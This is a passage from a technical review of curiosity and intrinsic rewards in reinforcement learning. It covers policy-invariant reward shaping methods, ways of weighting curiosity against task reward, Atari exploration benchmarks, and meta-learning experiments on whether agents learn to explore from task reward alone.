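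*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduces PBIM, a method for converting an existing intrinsic reward into a potential-based one without designing a potential. PBIM gives the intrinsic reward as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracts all the earlier intrinsic rewards, each scaled up to make up for discounting. In a three-step episode with γ = 0.9 and an intrinsic reward of 1 on each of the first two steps, the last step gives −(1/0.81 + 1/0.9) ≈ −2.35. Discounted to the start of the episode, this is −1.9, which cancels the 1 + 0.9 from the first two steps.

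At any point in the episode, the intrinsic rewards and repayments still to come add up to the negative of what the agent has already collected. The agent's next action can't change that total, so the agent gains nothing by choosing an action for its novelty. The argument holds only if an intrinsic reward doesn't depend on the agent's later actions, which excludes most versions of empowerment.

A more general method, Generalized Reward Matching or GRM, can take each reward back sooner, after a fixed delay. With no delay, the agent receives no intrinsic reward at all, and with a delay as long as the episode, the method is PBIM. In DoorKey with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the versions that also subtract the average bonus gave these results:

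| Added reward | Final steps per episode | Training steps to reach that level |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not learn | – |
| Ordinary count bonus | 62.0 | 6.1 million |
| Taken back at the end (PBIM) | 51.2 | 1.3 million |
| Taken back 10 steps later (GRM) | 38.0 | 1.2 million |
| Taken back 1 step later (GRM) | 37.5 | 1.7 million |

The converted rewards therefore led to faster learning and better final policies. The agent using PBIM still fell well short of the best policy, although the theorem covers it as fully as the others. This is possible because the theorem is about which policy is best, and an agent may not have found that policy when training stops. The reported spread was measured across parallel copies of the game, so it doesn't show how much independently trained agents would vary.

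### A harder game

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Forbes, Wang and colleagues tested these methods with random network distillation as the intrinsic reward. They used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents hardly ever score without an intrinsic reward.

With PBIM, the agent never scored a point. An episode can last 4,500 steps, and at γ = 0.99 a reward from the first step grows to about 10¹⁹ times its size by the time PBIM subtracts it at the end. These penalties were so large that the agent learned to stand still. GRM with a delay of one step avoided such large penalties but scored significantly worse than the unconverted reward.

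They also tried reducing λ steadily to zero by the middle of training. This agent did well at first, but its score fell quickly as the bonus disappeared and never recovered, even though it was then maximising only the task reward, which is what the designer wanted.

Their own method, ADOPS, changes the intrinsic reward only where it would affect the choice of action. The agent estimates future task reward and future intrinsic reward separately. Suppose its current policy is worth 10 in task reward and 2 in intrinsic reward, while going to the display is worth 9 and 4. The display has the higher total, 13 to 12, so ADOPS lowers its intrinsic reward by slightly more than 1. If the display were worth 9 and 2.5, its total would already be lower, at 11.5, and ADOPS would not change it. If an action is at least as good for the task as the current policy but has a lower combined value, ADOPS raises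 its intrinsic reward to make up the difference. Unlike potential-based shaping, ADOPS lets some actions bring more intrinsic reward than others over the whole episode.

The proof assumes that value estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy when changing one action in one state would give a clearly preferable one. Since the estimates are poor early in training, Forbes and colleagues also tried phasing the correction in gradually. Over 20 runs, this version scored significantly higher than random network distillation alone (p = 0.038), but they compared many methods, so this is modest evidence of an improvement. The evidence that ADOPS beats the earlier guaranteed methods is much stronger.

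### Potentials over the agent's whole history

Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling curiosity at the end of each episode, because what an agent has learned is still useful in the next one. They let the potential depend on the entire history *h*, across all episodes:

F = γφ(h_{t+1}) − φ(h_t)

The potential might be the number of different states the agent has ever visited, or its certainty about how the environment works. If γ = 1, information gain already has this form, and its potential is the negative entropy of the agent's belief.

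In meta-reinforcement learning, where an outer program trains an agent to learn new tasks, the original argument still holds. The history is part of the state in a Bayes-adaptive process, so the extra rewards cancel and every learning algorithm loses the same amount, φ(h₀). The Bayes-optimal algorithm therefore stays optimal. Lidayan and colleagues prove that only rewards of this form guarantee this in every set of environments. But the Bayes-optimal algorithm doesn't always lead to the best final policy, and the caterpillar with γ = 0.8, for example, would still never check the bush.

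They tested this on two-armed bandits, with one arm paying out with probability 0.1 and the other with 0.9, and ten pulls per game. Without an added reward, agents switched arms too often early in training. To encourage them to stay with a winner, the researchers used a potential equal to the number of times the agent had pulled whichever arm paid out first. Across ten runs, training reached good strategies sooner and still converged to the best one. When the researchers used the same number directly as a reward, agents kept pulling that arm regardless of later results and never reached the best strategy. If an agent switches after every failure until an arm pays out, the worse arm pays out first in about 6% of games.

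Ordinary reinforcement learning needs further conditions, because the history continues after the episode ends. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted extra rewards sum to γ^N φ(h_end) − φ(h_start), and the agent can influence the first term. Lidayan and colleagues require a potential that is bounded and never decreases, because setting the first term to zero would discard the memory the potential was meant to keep.

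Suppose the potential is the number of different levers an agent has tried, out of 100. It can increase at most 100 times during training, so the agent gains nothing from it in all but at most 100 episodes. More generally, for any small ε, there is a point in training after which no episode raises the potential by more than ε. From then on, a policy that maximises the combined return is within ε of the best task return. The theorem doesn't specify when that point comes.

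If the potential had no upper limit, a display with endless new images could keep raising it. If the potential could fall, the agent could raise it repeatedly. For example, a potential equal to the current prediction error rises when the agent turns to the display and falls when it looks away, so the agent could gain intrinsic reward in every episode by finishing in front of the display.

### Levers and a car in a valley

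Lidayan and colleagues tested the lever potential on an agent with 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10. They ran each condition 32 times with deep Q-learning. Agents with the potential tried more levers than agents that relied on random actions, and still learned to pull the right one every time.

Other agents received a bonus of ten times the entropy of their last ten pulls and kept switching between the right lever and others, because switching earned more in total. Using natural logarithms, rotating through ten levers that include the right one gives an average task reward of 1 plus a bonus of about 23, while always pulling the right lever gives a total of 10.

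In Mountain Car, a standard control problem, a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up to the goal and has to build momentum by first climbing the opposite slope. The task reward is −1 per step, for up to 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues compared three ways of using the car's distance from the bottom of the valley, with ten runs each:

- As a direct reward, distance made the car climb higher early in training. Eventually the car avoided the goal, because reaching it would have ended the supply of reward.
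- As a potential over states, distance did not prevent the car from learning the best policy, but it didn't help either. The car may have lost too much reward each time it rolled back, which it has to do to build momentum.
- As a potential over histories, they used a smoothed version of the greatest distance so far. Rolling back now carried no such penalty, and the car learned to reach the goal sooner.

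In these tests, the designers knew what a useful potential would look like. Converting a general measure of curiosity into a potential takes more work. For their row of eight states, Lidayan and colleagues replaced prediction error with two potentials: the error of a fixed model in each state, and the best accuracy so far of a learning model on a fixed set of transitions. With either potential, the agent found the task reward sooner and did not get stuck at the display. But they wrote the fixed model by hand, with an error of 0 at the start, 1 in the next three states and 3 in the four furthest away, so its potential guided the agent most of the way to the task reward. The accuracy potential also helped on its own, which is better evidence that the conversion can work.

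### Where the guarantees stand

Bahrpeyma compares these results in a survey from August 2026. Each has its own conditions:

| Added reward | What it leaves unchanged | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed potential over states | The best policies | Zero potential at the end of an episode |
| Potential that changes over time | The best policies | Same version of the potential for entering and leaving a state |
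| PBIM and GRM | The best policies | Tasks with episodes; no dependence on later actions |
| ADOPS | The best policies | Accurate value estimates; training settles only on stable policies |
| Potential over histories, many tasks | The Bayes-optimal learning algorithm | The outer program receives the extra reward |
| Potential over histories, one task | Nearly the best task return, eventually | Potential is bounded and never falls |

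Bahrpeyma explains that when a potential depends on the agent's own networks or memory, the theorem for changing potentials applies to a larger process that includes the learner's state, and doesn't automatically protect the best policy for the original task. The theorems also don't describe how a neural network will learn from a reward that keeps changing. In a 2025 experiment, Müller and Kudenko added a constant to every potential. This shouldn't change the best policy, but it measurably changed how well deep learning agents performed.

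### A benefit limited to learning

A reward that provably doesn't change the best policy can help only while the agent is still looking for that policy. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a fixed potential helps only as much as changing the agent's initial Q-values would. A Q-learning agent that receives the extra reward makes the same updates as one that receives no extra reward but starts with its estimates set to φ(s) instead of zero. With common ways of choosing actions, the two agents also behave identically. In the maze, a potential that rises towards the exit has the same effect as a good initial guess of each square's value.

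Converted intrinsic rewards do more than this because they change as the agent explores. But with PBIM and GRM, the agent benefits only until its value estimates reflect that these rewards are later subtracted. Forbes and colleagues therefore describe this delay as useful. An agent that learns too early that novelty brings no lasting gain stops exploring before it has found the task reward, while one that learns this too late may still be seeking novelty when training ends.

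The theorems therefore show that a reward is safe but not that it is useful, as the potential over states in Mountain Car illustrates. Some results do establish benefits. For example, Gupta and colleagues proved in 2022 that certain shaped rewards reduce the amount of data an exploring agent needs. In a game as hard as Montezuma's Revenge, an ordinary bonus with no guarantee can still be the better choice, because the agent may never get close enough to the best policy for a bias in that policy to matter.

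### Who should accept this standard

Policy invariance is a sensible requirement when the designer cares only about the task and the agent can eventually find the best policy. Anyone who derives curiosity from task reward can accept it too, but should apply it to the learning algorithm instead of the final policy.

Requiring an intrinsic reward to leave the best policy unchanged can be too strict for an agent with permanent limits. Singh and colleagues' forgetful bird needed its novelty reward throughout its life, and the reward worked because it changed the bird's objective. A reward derived from a potential over what the bird could see would have left its plan unchanged, provided the bird planned far enough ahead.

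People who regard curiosity as a goal in itself have a stronger reason to reject the requirement that an intrinsic reward leave the optimal policy unchanged. If the task reward is zero everywhere, a potential-based reward gives every policy the same return, −φ(s₀), so the agent has no reason to explore rather than stand still. Imposing the requirement on an occupancy-maximising agent, or on an active inference agent with no preferred outcomes, would remove its only objective. The intrinsic reward in these agents is meant to have a lasting effect on behaviour.

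People who value curiosity for its own sake can't treat every loss of task reward as a mistake, because an agent that leaves the goal for somewhere more interesting may be doing the right thing. The random display is a poor example because the agent learns nothing from it, so a defender of curiosity can blame the measure of novelty instead of curiosity itself. But the same choice arises with a place that really does offer something new at every step. The agent stays at the goal at λ = 1.9 and leaves for good at λ = 2.1, and anyone who values curiosity for its own sake has to say which is right.

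## What sets the weight between curiosity and reward?

In the example of the goal and the random display, the agent's best choice changes at λ = 2, but that threshold depends on how the designer scores the task. If the goal gave 10 points per step instead of 1, the threshold would be λ = 20, even though the task and the display were the same.

A designer therefore has to find a new λ for each combination of task and intrinsic reward, and the values differ enormously. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, tuned λ for four intrinsic rewards on Montezuma's Revenge, with the same learning algorithm each time:

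| Intrinsic reward | Best λ |
|---|---|
| Estimated visit counts, PixelCNN model | 0.1 |
| Prediction error in learned features (ICM) | 0.005 |
| Estimated visit counts, CTS model | 0.0005 |
| Random network distillation | 0.00005 |

PixelCNN and CTS are statistical models that estimate how often the agent has seen something like the current screen. Both are used to compute a curiosity reward of 1/√N̂, where N̂ is that estimate, but the best weight on that reward differs between them by a factor of 200.

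The same intrinsic reward also varies in size from game to game. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) calculates the λ at which random network distillation would give about as much reward as the game itself. It was 5 in Venture and 388 in Enduro.

### Why common units are not enough

One remedy is to rescale the intrinsic reward. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) divides it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of intrinsic returns. If the estimate is 0.02, an intrinsic reward of 0.01 becomes 0.5. This makes one value of λ usable in more games, but the designer still has to decide how many points one standard deviation should count for. Rescaling can also counteract the natural decline in intrinsic reward as the agent learns. If prediction errors and the estimated standard deviation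 both halve, the rescaled reward stays the same.

Even when the bonus is in the same units as the task reward, the designer still has to choose a weight, which sets how optimistic the agent is. In *Count Counts* (2025), a language model that solves reasoning problems receives a bonus equal to the standard deviation of its estimated future reward. Suppose one action has an estimated value of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has an estimated value of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The second action scores higher with a weight of 1 (0.80 to 0.75), but the first scores higher with a weight of 0.5 (0.725 to 0.70). *Count Counts* also standardises the bonus, which removes its units, and multiplies it by a coefficient so that it doesn't overpower the reward for correct answers. Active inference has a similar problem, because the sharpness of the agent's preferences acts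 as a weight even when both terms are in nats.

The best balance also shifts during training. An agent that has never found any task reward has little to lose by exploring, while one that has nearly mastered the task may lose a lot. A Bayes-optimal agent would in effect recalculate the weight at every step, as in the two-arm example, where the exact bonus falls to zero after one pull. Designers who can't do this calculation often use a constant. For example, *MIMEx* (Lin and Jabri, 2023) uses λ = 0.05 for all eight of its robot tasks.

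### The Atari record

Much of the early evidence for exploration bonuses came from Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues introduced pseudo-counts, which extend visit counts to screens the agent has never seen before. A model gives the current screen a probability ρ, trains on that screen once more, and then gives it a higher probability ρ′. The pseudo-count is

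N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.0297, N̂ is 2, as if the agent had seen this screen twice in 100 observations. The bonus is then 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Agents with this bonus reached 6,600 points.

Burda and colleagues' best agent using random network distillation went further, often finding 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level and occasionally completing it. An agent trained without any task reward still consistently found more than half of the rooms. Their method was the first to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. It used 1.97 billion frames of experience, about 20 times as many as the pseudo-count agent.

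Burda and colleagues estimated the returns from task reward and intrinsic reward separately, which let them use a different discount factor for each. The discount factors also affect the balance between the two, because a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to a return of 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. In their tests, a higher discount factor for task reward improved performance, while a higher one for intrinsic reward hurt exploration.

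Ali Taïga and colleagues then asked how much of this progress came from the bonuses. They added each bonus to Rainbow, a strong descendant of Q-learning, and trained every agent for 200 million frames. On Montezuma's Revenge, random network distillation and both kinds of pseudo-count averaged close to 5,000 points, so the newer bonus was no better than the older one. In six other games known for difficult exploration, the bonuses did not visibly outperform occasional random actions, and on Gravitar random actions did significantly better. Across 60 Atari games, the bonuses improved scores in a few and lowered them by roughly as much in others. Tuning λ on a different set of games didn't change this conclusion. Training five times as long didn't help in the difficult games either, except for random network distillation on Montezuma's Revenge.

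One possible explanation is that Rainbow already replays surprising experiences more often, so it can learn from a rare reward without a bonus that sends it back to the same place. The comparison was also narrow. An earlier version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), notes that it tested only the bonus from random network distillation, without other techniques that had been critical to that method's original score.

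Later systems have surpassed these scores. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues reported 400,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge with Go-Explore, which stores promising places, returns to them and explores from there. In 2020, Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard Atari set. As Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) explain in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Agent57 trains a family of policies with different discount factors and curiosity weights, and a controller learns which of them to use. So its designers didn't have to find one λ that suited every game.

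### Making the task a constraint

Chen and colleagues tried to remove the search for λ with a method called Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO). The agent maximises the weighted sum, but only among policies that earn as much task reward as the best possible policy:

maximise J_mix(π) subject to J_task(π) = max_π′ J_task(π′)

Here J_task is the expected task return and J_mix is the expected return for the weighted sum. Nobody knows the highest possible task return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy to estimate it. It turns the constraint into a penalty with a multiplier α ≥ 0, a standard technique known as a Lagrangian:

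min_α max_{π_mix} [ J_mix(π_mix) + α( J_task(π_mix) − max_{π_task} J_task(π_task) ) ]

The mixed policy, π_mix, loses α points for every point its task return falls below that of the task-only policy, π_task. It therefore maximises (1 + α) r_task + λ r_int, which makes the effective weight on curiosity λ/(1 + α). At the starting value of α = 0.5, this is two-thirds of λ. Since α can't be negative, the constraint can't raise the weight above λ, and no finite α reduces it to zero.

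Training alternates between the policies:

1. The mixed policy plays, and the task-only policy learns from the resulting experience.
2. When the objective stops improving, they swap. The task-only policy plays, and the mixed policy learns.
3. When this stage also stops improving, the algorithm updates the multiplier and starts again:

α ← α − η [ J_task(π_mix) − J_task(π_task) ]

Chen and colleagues used a step size of η = 0.005. With that step size, if the mixed policy earns 8 points and the task-only policy earns 10, α rises by 0.01 and curiosity counts for slightly less. If the mixed policy earns more than the task-only policy, α falls. This can happen only because the task-only policy is an approximation of the best policy for the task during training. The method also assumes that the two policies stay similar, because each learns from the other's experience.

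In a small test environment, the agent earned task reward by reaching a goal at the top, while objects that moved to random positions in a corridor at the bottom kept producing intrinsic reward. The agent with a plain bonus was drawn to the corridor and did worse than an agent with no bonus. EIPO did best. Its α fell at first, levelled off when the agent found the goal, and then rose.

### Results on 61 games

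Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per method and game. They measured the probability that a run of one method would beat a run of another on the same game, by any margin, and averaged it over the games. Ties counted as half. Random network distillation with a fixed λ beat task-only training with a probability of 0.49 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.52), much as Ali Taïga and colleagues' results would suggest. EIPO, using the same intrinsic reward, beat task-only training with a probability of 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67).

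Some of the improvement came from a simpler change. EIPO also divides the task reward by a running standard deviation, and Chen and colleagues tested this change separately. These are mean scores from four of the games:

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | James Bond | Star Gunner | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 13,416 | 21,036 | 102 |
| Fixed λ | 2,280 | 3,972 | 16,395 | 1,150 |
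| Fixed λ, task reward rescaled | 2,500 | 13,474 | 16,885 | 1,349 |
| Decaying λ, task reward rescaled | 2,217 | 12,322 | 32,326 | 1,452 |
| EIPO | 2,485 | 15,352 | 50,798 | 1,146 |

In James Bond, the plain bonus cut the score by 70%, and rescaling the task reward was enough to restore it. In Star Gunner, rescaling hardly helped, but EIPO more than doubled the task-only score. Across all the games, EIPO beat the rescaled bonus more often than not.

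EIPO's constraint didn't clearly help where curiosity was already useful. In the 30 games where the plain bonus had beaten task-only training, the plain bonus had a median score 1.22 times the task-only score, after subtracting the score of random play. EIPO's was 1.13 times, with overlapping intervals. Selecting these games favours the plain bonus, so the result doesn't show that EIPO is worse there. EIPO had the higher mean, but almost all of that mean comes from Montezuma's Revenge, where the task-only agent scored nearly zero.

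Chen and colleagues also tuned λ for the plain bonus in six games, trying values that made the intrinsic reward much smaller than the task reward, much larger, or somewhere in between. No setting worked consistently. Making the two rewards about equal greatly improved the score in James Bond but lowered it in Yars' Revenge. A large weight also beat a small one in James Bond, even though researchers regard it as an easy game to explore. EIPO did better than the plain bonus even when the bonus's λ was tuned separately for each game.

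EIPO's gains were less consistent when ICM replaced random network distillation and the starting α and step size stayed the same. In Kaboom, the screen flashes bright colours when the agent dies, so ICM rewards dying. EIPO reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. In Enduro, EIPO performed poorly because it couldn't switch curiosity off completely. A designer who changes the intrinsic reward may therefore have to tune EIPO's own settings, which are meant to replace the tuning of λ.

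### Schedules and a rising floor

A simpler way to adjust the balance is to reduce λ steadily during training. In Chen and colleagues' tests this worked better than a fixed λ, but EIPO beat it with a probability of 0.59. EIPO's α rose over time in most games, which has much the same effect as reducing λ, but fell in some. In Carnival, the agent gave more weight to curiosity near the end of training, and its score jumped.

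To set a schedule, the designer must guess when the agent will have explored enough. This may explain why fading the bonus helped Garg and colleagues' agents but ruined Forbes and colleagues' agent on Montezuma's Revenge. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* recommends a bonus that fades by itself once the agent understands the part of the environment it is in. The bonus can then disappear in a familiar room while staying strong in a new one.

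*CIM* (Constrained Intrinsic Motivation; Zheng, Ma and Wang, 2022) reverses the roles of the two rewards by having the agent maximise an intrinsic objective, the variety of states it visits, subject to a minimum task return. The minimum is always slightly higher than the return the agent has just achieved. If the agent misses it, a multiplier μ rises. The weight on curiosity is 1/max(μ, 1), so it falls as μ rises above 1.

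Suppose the minimum is 1.2 times the latest success rate. An agent that has never succeeded has a minimum of zero, so curiosity keeps its full weight. At a success rate of 50%, the minimum is 60%. An agent that always succeeds has an impossible minimum of 120%, so μ keeps rising and the weight on curiosity approaches zero. In practice, the method acts as a decay schedule that starts at the first success instead of at a time the designer chooses.

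Only this agent consistently solved all three simulated robot tasks, in which rewards were rare. But Zheng and colleagues had also specified which kinds of variety mattered, an advantage most of the competing methods lacked. For example, a humanoid that had to stand up received intrinsic reward only for varying its height and upward speed, out of 376 measurements. Performance fell when the researchers removed the constraint and kept everything else, which is better evidence that the constraint helps.

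### Learning the weight during training

Recent methods adjust the weight in more detail. Nguyen and Nguyen replace the single λ with one that depends on the state:

r = r_task + cβ(s) r_int

Here *c* is a constant, and a small neural network outputs β(s), which lies between 0.1 and 2. The network learns to increase the correlation between the weighted intrinsic reward and the task return that follows. If two doors are equally unfamiliar but only one tends to lead to the goal, the network gives more weight to novelty at that door.

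Compared with five fixed weights, the learned weight β made the agent learn faster and more reliably in four of five small grid worlds, including DoorKey. In the fifth, a large empty room with a goal, it had no clear advantage. Nearly every early episode there ended with a task return of zero, so the network had no correlation to learn from and β hardly changed.

Correlation is also an imperfect guide to where exploring is useful. States near a goal tend to have high returns whether or not curiosity helped the agent reach them, so the network may increase curiosity where the agent needs it least. The designer still sets *c*, which controls the overall strength.

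*SuS* (2026) learns how to weight two kinds of intrinsic reward during training. In *CDE* (2025), a language model receives a bonus for answers that are surprising given its own predictions, up to a set fraction of the task reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a wrong answer gets no bonus, so it can't outscore a correct one. The method also reduces the bonus as training proceeds. The designer chooses the fraction, a scaling factor and the rate of reduction.

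All the methods that adjust curiosity by its effect on the task need some task reward. Before the first success, Nguyen and Nguyen's network has nothing to correlate, and nothing raises Zheng and colleagues' multiplier. EIPO's update is also zero if both policies earn nothing. The designer's choice therefore still largely sets the weight on curiosity when the agent depends on curiosity most.

### A ranking or a trade-off

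If an agent solved EIPO's constrained problem exactly, it would always put task reward ahead of curiosity instead of trading one against the other. In the example of the goal and the display, it would stay at the goal at any λ, because leaving would reduce its task return. Curiosity would only affect its choice between policies that are equally good for the task, such as two routes of the same length. As with the shaping theorems, any benefit for the task has to come during learning. Chen and colleagues accept this and call intrinsic rewards "just auxiliary training signals".

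A fixed minimum below the highest possible task return lets the agent give up some task return for intrinsic reward. Suppose the agent must earn at least 8 of the 10 available points of task return, and maximises intrinsic reward within that limit. It could settle at the goal with 80% probability and at the display with 20% probability. No fixed λ makes this mixture better than all others, because even at λ = 2, where the two places are worth the same, every mixture is equally good.

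The designer still has to choose the minimum, but it is easier to judge than λ because it is in units of task reward. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* instead describes the weighted sum in terms of a constraint on exploration, with the designer setting the total intrinsic reward the agent should collect. That total is in counts, errors or nats, so the problem of units returns.

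None of these constraints derives the balance from a deeper objective that contains both goals. Someone who values curiosity for its own sake could still prefer a fixed minimum for task reward to EIPO's ranking, because the minimum lets the agent give up some task reward for knowledge. They would need a separate argument for setting that minimum at 80% instead of 50%.

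## Can task reward alone teach an agent to explore?

If agents could learn to explore from task reward alone, designers would not have to choose a weight for curiosity. In a Bayes-adaptive process, the policy with the highest expected task return explores as much as it should. But designers also need a training method that finds this policy, and two meta-reinforcement learning experiments give conflicting evidence on whether ordinary training does.

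In both experiments, the agent attempts each task several times before getting a new one, and it can remember its earlier attempts. The researchers train it on many tasks this way so that it learns a policy that uses the results of those attempts.

### Exploring because tasks repeat

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, give the example of a child playing hide-and-seek. She checks unfamiliar hiding places because knowing them will help her win later rounds, and she needs no separate curiosity to do it. They proposed that an agent trained only on reward will explore in the same way under three conditions:

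- The task repeats, so information from early attempts stays useful.
- The agent remembers those attempts.
- Training gives an action credit for rewards that come much later.

Researchers adapted Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to estimate the value of each possible action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. They gave it no exploration bonus. In the simplest test, it chose between three slot-machine arms with fixed but unknown chances of paying out. After each pull, new arms replaced the old ones with probability 1/n, so a set of arms lasted n pulls on average.

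They compared the agent with Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a random guess of each arm's payout probability from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest guess. Suppose one arm is known to pay out with probability 0.6, and an untried arm's probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The guess for the untried arm exceeds 0.6 in 40% of draws, so Thompson sampling has a 40% chance of trying it on the next pull. An agent that compared averages would never try the untried arm, because that arm's average is 0.5.

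In the results, 0 is the score of random choice and 1 is the score of an agent that always knows the best arm:

| Average pulls per set of arms | Thompson sampling | Agent trained on reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.614 | 0.704 |
| 10 | 0.339 | 0.509 |
| 3 | 0.092 | 0.325 |
| 1 | −0.066 | 0.043 |

Thompson sampling is designed for very long games, which helps explain why an agent trained on short ones could beat it. The last row had to be near zero because, when the arms change after every pull, nothing the agent learns about them is useful. Even a Bayes-optimal agent would do no better than chance.

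The agent's score also depended on how much of its record it could read. With an average of 30 pulls per set, it scored −0.052 when it could read only the last 32 tokens (units of text), 0.547 with 64, 0.792 with 256 and 0.704 with 1,024, so more memory was not always better.

The third condition was unnecessary in this game. Rentschler and Roberts trained another version of the agent only on the reward from the next pull, and it did about as well. They suggest that the model's estimates vary almost randomly with the details of its record, much like the guesses in Thompson sampling, and vary less as evidence accumulates. They have not established this theoretically. If they are right, much of the agent's exploration in the bandit game may have been a side effect of noisy estimates. The version trained on the next pull had no incentive to gather information, so a good score in this game doesn't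 show that an agent has learned to explore because exploring increases later reward.

Their second test provides better evidence. The agent repeatedly crossed the same FrozenLake grid, with a reward of 1/t for reaching the goal in t steps. With 30 attempts per grid on average, it scored 0.670 when training counted rewards from later attempts and 0.408 when training counted only the current attempt's reward. The difference suggests that the agent learned to gather information for later use. But in some trials it never found the goal, and in others it found it early by chance and stopped exploring. The worst failures came from repeatedly walking into walls.

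Some of the exploration also came from outside the agent. All the training data came from uniformly random actions, so the agent never had to find informative experience. Before each test, the researchers also filled its memory with a record of random actions, and differences between these records probably caused much of the variation in its first choices. The experiment shows that a network can learn to explore from task reward if its experience is varied, but in a long maze, random data would contain almost no reward.

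### How training can teach an agent not to explore

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, let agents collect their own training data and found that they could learn to avoid exploring. This happens when exploring gives up reward at first and is worthwhile only if the agent then reliably uses what it finds. It happens in four steps:

1. At the start of training, the agent acts almost randomly and can't make use of information.
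2. Exploring therefore lowers its total reward.
3. Training on total reward teaches it to avoid exploring.
4. Without exploring, it never gets the information it would need to practise using, so it stays stuck.

Suppose a safe arm gives a reward of 0.5 per pull, and an unknown arm either always gives 2 or always gives −2, with equal probability. The agent has ten pulls. If it tests the unknown arm once and then keeps pulling the better arm, it expects 0 from the test and 1.25 from each of the other nine pulls, a total of 11.25. If it always pulls the safe arm, it gets 5. But an untrained agent chooses at random after the first pull, so it expects a total of 2.25 from the other nine pulls whichever arm it pulled first. Testing the unknown arm first therefore lowers its expected total by 0.5 compared with pulling the safe arm first, so training makes it test less often.

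Norman and Clune showed this with three existing methods. RL² trains a network with memory to maximise total reward over a series of attempts. VariBAD also learns an explicit belief about which task the agent is facing. HyperX adds a novelty reward that fades to zero during training.

In Norman and Clune's bandit game, one arm always gave a reward of 0.5, while the others averaged 0 as a group, though some were much better. In four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the safe arm and scored exactly 50 over 100 pulls. When Norman and Clune changed the safe arm's reward to 0, RL² learned to explore and scored well, although this version of the game offered less reward. This shows that the safe arm, not the difficulty of the game, had kept RL² from exploring.

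The second task was a dark grid with hidden rewards between −4 and 2, which stayed in the same places across the agent's ten attempts. Only a third of the rewards were positive, and those averaged 1. Stepping on an unknown reward therefore gave −1 on average, but if the agent returned only to the positive ones, each discovery added an average of 1/3 to every later attempt. Exploration increased total reward only if the agent came back more than three times. In the third task, a maze, the agent could see three reward locations, each with a 30% chance of giving 1, but couldn't tell which gave 1 and which gave −1.

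Norman and Clune's own method, First-Explore, did much better on all three. These are the average total rewards:

| Task | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX | First-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with a safe arm | 56.1 | – | – | 127.7 |
| Dark treasure rooms | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2.0 |
| Maze | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

In the maze, RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot, so they avoided the bad rewards but also missed the good ones. HyperX's novelty reward did not solve the problem. In the treasure rooms, it made the agent move around more, but mostly through places it had already visited, and the agent failed to use what it found.

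### Learning to explore for someone else

First-Explore trains one policy to explore and another to exploit, using a single network with two outputs. An exploring attempt counts as successful if the exploiting policy then earns more than it has on any earlier attempt. An exploiting attempt counts as successful if it matches or beats the best so far. Each policy learns to imitate its own successful attempts. After training, the designers test different numbers of exploring attempts before the switch to exploiting, and keep the number that gives the highest total reward.

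The exploring policy's only reward is the task return that the other policy earns later. Low return during its own attempt doesn't count against it, so training doesn't teach it to avoid exploring. Since there is no intrinsic bonus, the designer has no weight λ to set.

The results don't completely isolate the effect of separating the two policies. First-Explore also beat the other methods on the easier versions of the bandit and treasure tasks, where exploring carried no penalty, so some of its advantage came from other differences in design or training. In the bandit game, Thompson sampling scored 123.3 without any training across games, close to First-Explore's 127.7. First-Explore's result in the treasure rooms was more impressive. It learned to explore for two attempts and then exploit, which earned more than the 1.78 scored by a hand-written policy that explored perfectly for one attempt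 and then exploited perfectly.

The exploring policy gets credit only for the next exploiting attempt, so it may miss discoveries that become useful only in combination with later ones. Bad rewards received while exploring also hardly affect it, which can make it unsafe. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that endangers people while trying out a new recipe. They suggest also training the policy to avoid safety risks, but the designer would then have to balance two objectives.

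### What is optimal and what training finds

The two experiments are compatible because they tested training under different conditions. Rentschler and Roberts' bandit game had no arm that was known to be safe, and FrozenLake had no negative rewards, so the agent had little to lose by exploring. Their training data was also fixed in advance, so an agent that learned to avoid exploring could not make the data less informative. This removes the fourth step of the failure. Q-learning probably helped too, because it values an action by assuming the best actions will follow, so the agent's current mistakes affect that value less.

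Norman and Clune's results also support the view that curiosity follows from task reward. First-Explore earned more task reward by exploring, so exploring was the better policy under RL²'s own training objective, but RL² failed to learn it. When an agent avoids exploration, the fault may therefore lie in the training method rather than the task reward.

Reward-only training can also work at a large scale. Norman and Clune point to AdA, a 2023 agent that adapted to complex new tasks about as quickly as people do. But its developers noted that it always maximised the reward from its current attempt, so its tasks may not have required it to give up reward first.

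### Language models and the loss of variety

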